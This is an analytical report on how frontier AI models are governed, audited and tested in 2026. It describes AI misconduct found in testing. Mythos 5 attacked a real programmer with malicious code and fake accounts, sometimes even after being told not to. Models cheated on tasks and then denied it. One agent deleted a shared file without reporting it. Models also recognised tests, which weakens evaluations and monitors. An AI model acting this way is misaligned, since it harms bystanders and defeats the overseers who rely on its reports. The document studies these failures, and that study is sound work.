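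By November OpenAI had a wider process, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on keeping the model in a sealed computer environment without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of that environment, which is a good way to look for what Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. Reviewers then decide whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it has access to.

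The individual veto is a safeguard because a head of safety who objects does not have to win over the others. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and some are responsible for getting the research done. OpenAI only has to persuade its own managers, whereas the operator of a North Sea platform has to persuade a regulator to accept its safety case. Under the November document, OpenAI's advisory group "may" review the managers' decisions but does not have to.

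### Europe: a code that leaves the threshold to the company

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that could pose a "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must assess and reduce the risk, but the Act does not explain in detail how. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, describes the steps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

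A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes its own criteria for accepting a risk, tests each model against them, and releases the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must justify those criteria and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Under the Code, independent evaluators should also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

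Companies do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This goes beyond a compliance review because officials can challenge a company's judgment of what risk is acceptable, but they would usually do so after the public had started using the model.

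In EU product law, technical standards normally define such general terms, and a company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their 2025 deadline and have still not finished. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties on frontier models were not postponed, but the European standards for those models are also unfinished, so the most detailed text on these duties is still a code intended as a stopgap.

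### California and New York: promises that the state can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

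*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, defends this approach. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and gives the state evidence for writing better rules later. The report also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

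SB 53 regulates how companies manage risk, so a company can comply without showing that a catastrophe has become less likely. The law makes voluntary promises enforceable, but this gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* meets the "baseline" legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go further. Separating the two is sensible if the definitions differ, but it probably makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

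New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. "Unreasonable" would also have needed interpretation, but courts or officials would have made the final decision about its meaning. Illinois has followed California's approach too.

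### Washington: the power to stop a model without a published rule

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a developer can volunteer a model for evaluation. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests, and the government helps choose the trusted partners. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners.

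The order explicitly does not create a licence or any other mandatory approval, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

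The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the export controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic privately agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos 5 returned only for approved US organisations.

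OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was by then waiting for government approval, and Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the government was in effect licensing AI models. The government completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) also called the system licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions*, and noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

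Under this system, unlike those in Europe and California, the government can block a model's release. But a developer cannot design a model to meet a standard it has not seen, and researchers cannot judge whether an unpublished standard is adequate. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The government has good reason to keep some tests classified, since they might help attackers, but that does not justify hiding the list of duties or the grounds for appeal.

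| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Who can stop a release | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Its staff, sometimes with outside testers | The company | Which risks are "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | Its managers | Its managers | Whether protections are "sufficient" |
| EU AI Act and Code | The EU sets duties, and the company sets its risk criteria | The company, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The company before release, the Commission afterwards | Which risks are acceptable |
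| California's SB 53 | The state sets duties, and the company writes the framework | The company, which reports to the state | The company | Risk thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | The company, under a new state office | The company | Much the same |
| US federal framework | Federal agencies, in an unpublished text | Federal agencies | Officially only the company, but in practice also the Commerce Department | Which models qualify and which partners to trust |

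### What a compliance review could look like

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its safety framework. They rate six kinds of reviewer on expertise, reputation and ability to keep secrets. The "Big Four" accounting firms, which audit nearly all large companies, know how to run a compliance review and handle sensitive material, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist firms that evaluate AI models have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, although shared responsibility can make it unclear who is to blame for a mistake.

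The reviewer could draw on four levels of evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to manage safety. Internal reports and process documents show whether it has set up procedures to do so. Interviews with staff and observation of their work can show whether they follow those procedures. Technical evidence, such as test results, system logs and the reviewer's own experiments on the model, lets the reviewer check the company's claims directly. Each level reveals more than the one before, but costs more and exposes more of the company's secrets.

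Next, the reviewer has to make the framework measurable. Homewood and colleagues quote a promise by Anthropic that it "may" ask for outside advice, which the company could not break whatever it did. They want companies to state what would trigger a consultation. A reviewer can grade the promises as written, or break each one into specific controls. The paper's sample controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release include naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. A reviewer could also grade how mature each process is, on a scale from improvised to optimised.

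Specific controls are much easier to check, but a company could name its two monitors, hold its quarterly reviews and still have a safety case that was wrong. BP's audits before the Texas City explosion had this problem. A reviewer who checks controls also needs to ask whether they achieve their aim, which an adequacy review already does.

The paper combines these choices into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
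|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public statements | Also process documents and staff interviews | All four levels |
| Measure | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
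| Public result | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

Companies may object that outside reviewers could leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They reply that banks and cloud companies manage the same risk by limiting and recording what each reviewer sees, and that reviewers may also find security flaws.

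The packages' more basic limit is that the reviews they describe are voluntary. The company chooses the reviewer, pays the fees and decides how much to show. Even under the comprehensive package, it can proceed without complying in every area. A yearly review is also slow for this industry. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, so several models might be released and replaced between reviews.

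### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against regulations and the industry's best practice. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company because a model can do damage inside it before any customer uses the model, as the Hugging Face incident later showed.

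The proposal ranks audits by how much confidence they justify:

- **Level 1** is the best that existed in January 2026. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly report on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's word and can assess risks across the organisation. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
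- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them so.

This scale is useful because it discourages people from treating every audit as equally good evidence. An auditor at level 1 could miss the kind of thing that Boeing's reviewers left out of their reports to the FAA, or that PIP's staff hid before inspections. Even a level 4 audit would rule out only deception, because an auditor with complete access to an honest company might still share its mistaken beliefs.

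Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Thorough reviews of slow-moving matters such as management would continue at intervals, a new model or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for smaller changes in between. They also propose stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and making people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. Insurers and government buyers could create demand for audits by asking for them. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, so they may gain from this demand, but they also call for a body that can remove bad auditors.

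### The reviews that have taken place

Outsiders have mostly reviewed individual models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and both governments have continued such work. Britain's AI Security Institute had three years of testing experience by October 2026, according to its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so it can find a danger but cannot stop a release.

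Private reviewers have gone further in a few cases. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR assessed whether Anthropic's argument held, so this was closer to an adequacy review than a check of paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic also hold certificates under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security that does not cover whether a model is safe to release.

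Reviews of whether a company has kept the promises in its whole framework are at an earlier stage. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, committed to commissioning them by 2025. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant access under private contracts and can influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. If Anthropic keeps the promise, evaluators will no longer have to negotiate access before each release and may see problems the company would not have chosen to show them.

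### Who should do the checking

Stein and colleagues would give the most safety-critical tests to public bodies, while Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors overseen by an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards the government would approve. They model it on the board that has supervised US financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. ETV Bharat reports that people in the AI industry have similar doubts about the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

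Both designs need someone to decide what a good audit is. David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), argue that writing more audit standards could do harm, because AI changes so quickly that companies would face inconsistent and outdated texts. They want a permanent board to keep revising the methods and to examine how companies develop models as well as the finished products. This would help keep standards current, but it would also give a great deal of influence to whoever appoints the board.

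Three of the companies under review are now setting up their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* says its planned work includes rules for reporting incidents and a system for accrediting auditors. The companies first sought a joint system with the government, but that effort stalled.

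The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares the planned body to the one through which US brokers regulate themselves. Unlike the brokers' body, it would not answer to a government regulator. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects common oversight and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Nuclear operators made peer review work after Three Mile Island, but they also had a government regulator and knew that one company's meltdown could ruin them all. AI companies may not feel as exposed to each other's accidents.

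OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules. In a policy statement, it backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

A sharp argument about auditors' qualifications arose in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

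One argument against licensing evaluators yet is that few people can do this work, and a licence based on today's methods might exclude those who invent better ones. Official recognition also did not make the certifiers of PIP's breast implants or Grenfell Tower's cladding reliable. But without licensing, a company can keep looking until it finds a lenient evaluator, and nobody can bar that evaluator from the work. Provisional licences, with random checks on evaluators' work, would partly address both concerns.

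The court test is harder to defend for extreme risks. It would improve on the secret negotiations over Fable 5, because the government would have to produce evidence and Anthropic could answer it. But the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, just as Thiokol's engineers, the night before the Challenger launch, had to prove that flying was unsafe. Very rare failures leave little evidence beforehand, so a judge might have to allow a dangerous model because nobody could yet show that disaster was imminent.

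OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first limit, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. To set the limits, OpenAI favours a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

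## Artificial intelligence: what tests and reviews have established

Any limit on AI models, whoever enforces it, depends on someone finding out what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Outside testers are now fairly good at showing what a model can do, but they have much more trouble showing how it will behave once people use it for real work.

### A test of what models can do

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. AISI had planted a route for attackers in each of its earlier networks but not in this one, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol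 failed every time.

It is less clear how far this applies to a real company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists differences that AISI reported. The break-in was easier because no human defenders were watching, the software lacked the latest fixes, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models had no human help, and AISI thinks better tools or a bigger budget would have improved their results. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

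The problem of relevance arises here too, though the testers recorded the mismatches they knew about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it still told British organisations to reassess their risks. That advice seems reasonable given the evidence.

Testers learn less from a failed attempt than from a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not break in with the tools and budget it had. Capability tests can therefore give good reason for alarm, but a model's failure in them is weak grounds for certifying it.

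### The study of the July 2026 incident

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In late July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of seven models, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. It found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 treated an unconnected programmer as part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the programmer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval. The programmer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

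AISI's researchers then investigated why this had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe an experiment that replayed the incident without any connection to the internet:

1. They stopped the original record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and took the summary of its work so far that the model would normally continue from.
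2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. In some runs they let the model carry on, while another AI system simulated the outside world. In others they simply asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the question was whether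 the programmer was real.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had reported something similar a year earlier, with models that cheated on tasks but disavowed cheating when asked about it. A reviewer who interviews a model about its intentions therefore learns little about what it will do during a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the programmer, all favouring the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lacked detailed information about the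 training.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each one two to five times per model for the main results.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
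| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but should not be treated as equally safe. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past them. A certificate that recorded only the score would omit the reason GPT-5.5 stopped.

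The experiments cover only hacking exercises, and an AI model both simulated the environment and classified the results. The explanations for the models' behaviour come from their own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove it. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure may not apply to real work.

AISI was also investigating its own accident. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises its thorough disclosure but asks why it was running such tests without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding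 live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests. Anthropic published a separate analysis, and AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review. Few of the private certifiers in earlier disasters were this open about their mistakes.

### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises. They also recognised more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

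In December AISI reported a much higher figure for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

The 96% figure counts cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not cases in which it was sure of this or behaved better because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from sensitivity to it. A model could suspect a test every time and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, as Anthropic asks its models to do. So the figure does not show that the model was hiding anything, or that its good results were false.

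If a model suspects a test in most runs, testers have very little evidence about how it behaves when it does not. Suppose they run 300 exercises and see no misconduct. By the formula for failure-free testing, they can be 95% confident that the model would misbehave in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 12 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. At the same confidence level, 12 clean runs are compatible with misconduct in as many as 22% of cases. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 12 runs without writing it down.

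Test awareness can also distort results in either direction. A model that treats its target as fake may do things it would not do to a real person, so the test exaggerates the danger. A model that treats the situation as a likely test of its conduct may behave unusually well, so the test understates the danger.

Testers could measure the effect by making the same exercise more or less realistic and comparing the results. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 contains few such comparisons. Anthropic did examine the model's internal states, and it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

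Regulators have dealt with products that detect tests before. In 2015 US officials announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. People at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can become sensitive to tests without anyone planning it, so an auditor may find no guilty engineer or incriminating document.

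Monitoring models in real use, often by having one AI system review another's actions and reasoning, is the equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made the conduct look legitimate.

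### Comparing how often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public comparison of many models in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, getting a good score without properly doing the task. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

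*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant was run five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, so the comparison gives buyers information that a developer might not have volunteered. Small differences among the top-ranked models are much less informative. The design implies at least 125 runs per model. With 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single run, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.02% to 4.4%. That interval includes the 4.1% that Gray Swan reported for two of Anthropic's models. Repeated runs of one scenario also resemble each other,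 so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

In October the non-profit Center for AI Safety published CheatBench, in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Those figures are well above the ones from Gray Swan's test, where Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Opus 5.5 did far better than Grok on both tests, but the other rankings differed. OpenAI's models took the top four places on Gray Swan's test, while the runner-up on CheatBench was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39%, so any OpenAI models in that test must have cheated at least that often. Newer model versions may explain some of the difference. Still, a law that capped cheating at, say, 5% would mean little unless it also specified the test.

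Gray Swan's best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have scored low because it worked honestly, because it recognized the test, or some of each. OpenAI acknowledges more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra, in a report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Testers may also miss some cheating, so AISI treats the cheating rates in its own tests as lower bounds.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. It ranked Nvidia's open model among the worst for cheating, which is some reassurance about its independence, but the arrangement should still be monitored.

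Even the best score may not be good enough. An agent that has 100 chances to cheat in a day and takes 0.8% of them will cheat nearly once a day. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

### The missing numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody with the authority to decide how close to zero the risk from AI must be has done so. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and should aim for about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and that, in a democracy, society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and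 Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

They are right that society could choose a limit before anyone knows how to show that a model meets it, but the choice needs care. Starr's upper limit works out to one death a year per 10,000 people. A technology that killed people at that rate would barely meet it, and so would one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, or about a 1% chance of human extinction in a century. Engineers therefore also limit the probability of a single event with many deaths, and extreme risks need a much stricter limit of this kind.

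Showing that a new technology meets such a limit is harder. Confirming from experience that AI causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without one. Running more copies of a model would not shorten the wait, because the limit covers all of them together. The alternative is to calculate the risk, but nobody has a list of an AI model's parts comparable to the one engineers had for reactors. Even with that list, and with failure rates for many of the parts, the official 1975 estimate of the risk of a reactor meltdown was probably several times too low.

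A regulator could still start with limits that testers can check, such as 1% on how often a model cheats in a named test. For catastrophes, a company could at least state how confident it is in its estimate of the risk, as Littlewood and Strigini wanted for software, though an honest company might have to admit that it cannot justify any useful figure.

Most existing tests were not built to assess extreme risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified 170 of them, or 81%, as testing only for known dangers. About 79% relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

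The reviewers use an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, to show how a pass rate can mislead. The model refused similar shares of requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%), but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request gives about 11 self-harm failures and 69 hate failures per million requests. These figures don't measure which failures do more damage, and they are accurate only if the test questions resemble real ones. In November, Anthropic argued that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

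A fixed test can hardly cover a danger nobody has thought of, so the 81% figure is less damning than it sounds. A boiler's pressure test also checks for a known danger. The figure becomes a problem when a company presents a good score on known dangers as evidence that a model is safe in general.

### Whether the model itself is the danger

Kroll and colleagues think better benchmarks would still not measure safety, because safety, much as Leveson argues, is a property of a whole system, including the managers, users and incentives around a model. Their example is software that US health services used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used patients' past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. An audit that checked only how accurately the software predicted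 costs could have passed it.

They warn that AI developers are adopting "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning audits and paperwork that focus on the model but don't address how they would prevent harm. They recommend senior safety staff, rewards for people who raise awkward objections, and serious self-examination after near misses. They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, because they think it distracts from how real systems fail. They deny that AI is so new that safety has to be reinvented for it.

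Other researchers think AI does present a new kind of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Unlike a corroded valve, such a system might try to evade inspection. Someone who accepts this will doubt that good organisation and ordinary tests are enough. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues that if models are good enough at evading detection, developers should not expect current assessments to catch one with consistently bad aims.

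The July incident provides evidence for both sides. Much of it fits Kroll and colleagues' account. AISI had left internet access open without live monitoring, and the summary Mythos 5 was working from described real people as "personas", which encouraged the mistake. Better controls could have prevented the incident whatever the model's tendencies. But Mythos 5 continued even in experiments where the researchers had removed the misleading words. Unlike the faulty components in older accidents, it had also created false identities and disguised its code.

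Specialists in older fields of safety science have experience with people who deceive inspectors, as PIP's staff did, but now the product under test may do so too. That is a good reason to supplement the methods that Kroll and colleagues recommend with methods from security, where engineers assume an opponent. It is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an assigned exercise, and a programmer was able to stop it just by reading the code.

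### Whether AI can learn from its failures as aviation did

Certification has worked best for designs that change slowly, stay in service for a long time and have their failures thoroughly investigated. AI models change quickly, and each version has a short service life. In AISI's exercises, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 32% with GPT-6 Astra, and fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1. A reviewer could not have predicted either result from the previous version, even if the models' awareness of being tested explains part of the change.

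The AI industry has made the most progress in investigating incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its past test runs and found three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported in August. Configuration mistakes in third-party testing environments had let the models reach the internet, so third-party testing had helped cause the incidents. OpenAI, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Anthropic's figure is especially useful because it includes the number of runs searched, which gives a rate of about one in 47,000. But most of those runs may have had no access to the internet, in which case the rate among runs that did was much higher.

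Laws in California, New York and the EU require, or soon will require, developers to report serious incidents to officials. Public collections of incidents are a poorer source than these reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards with AI-generated summaries. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), concerns a research experiment in which agents outperformed people and also found ways to cheat. The experiment is worth knowing about, but counting it alongside a real break-in would give a meaningless total. Investigators can use such a collection to find cases, but not to work out how often something goes wrong or why.

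Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for US pilots, controllers and mechanics to report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI version could collect cases in which a monitor stopped an agent just in time, along with the number of runs, so researchers could calculate rates. Companies would probably report more if the body receiving the reports did not also fine them.

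Investigators also need access that does not depend on goodwill. The NTSB can demand evidence after a crash, but AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 AISI said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By October AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, and its study of the July incident included Mythos 5.1. But the minister responsible conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about whether such access will last.
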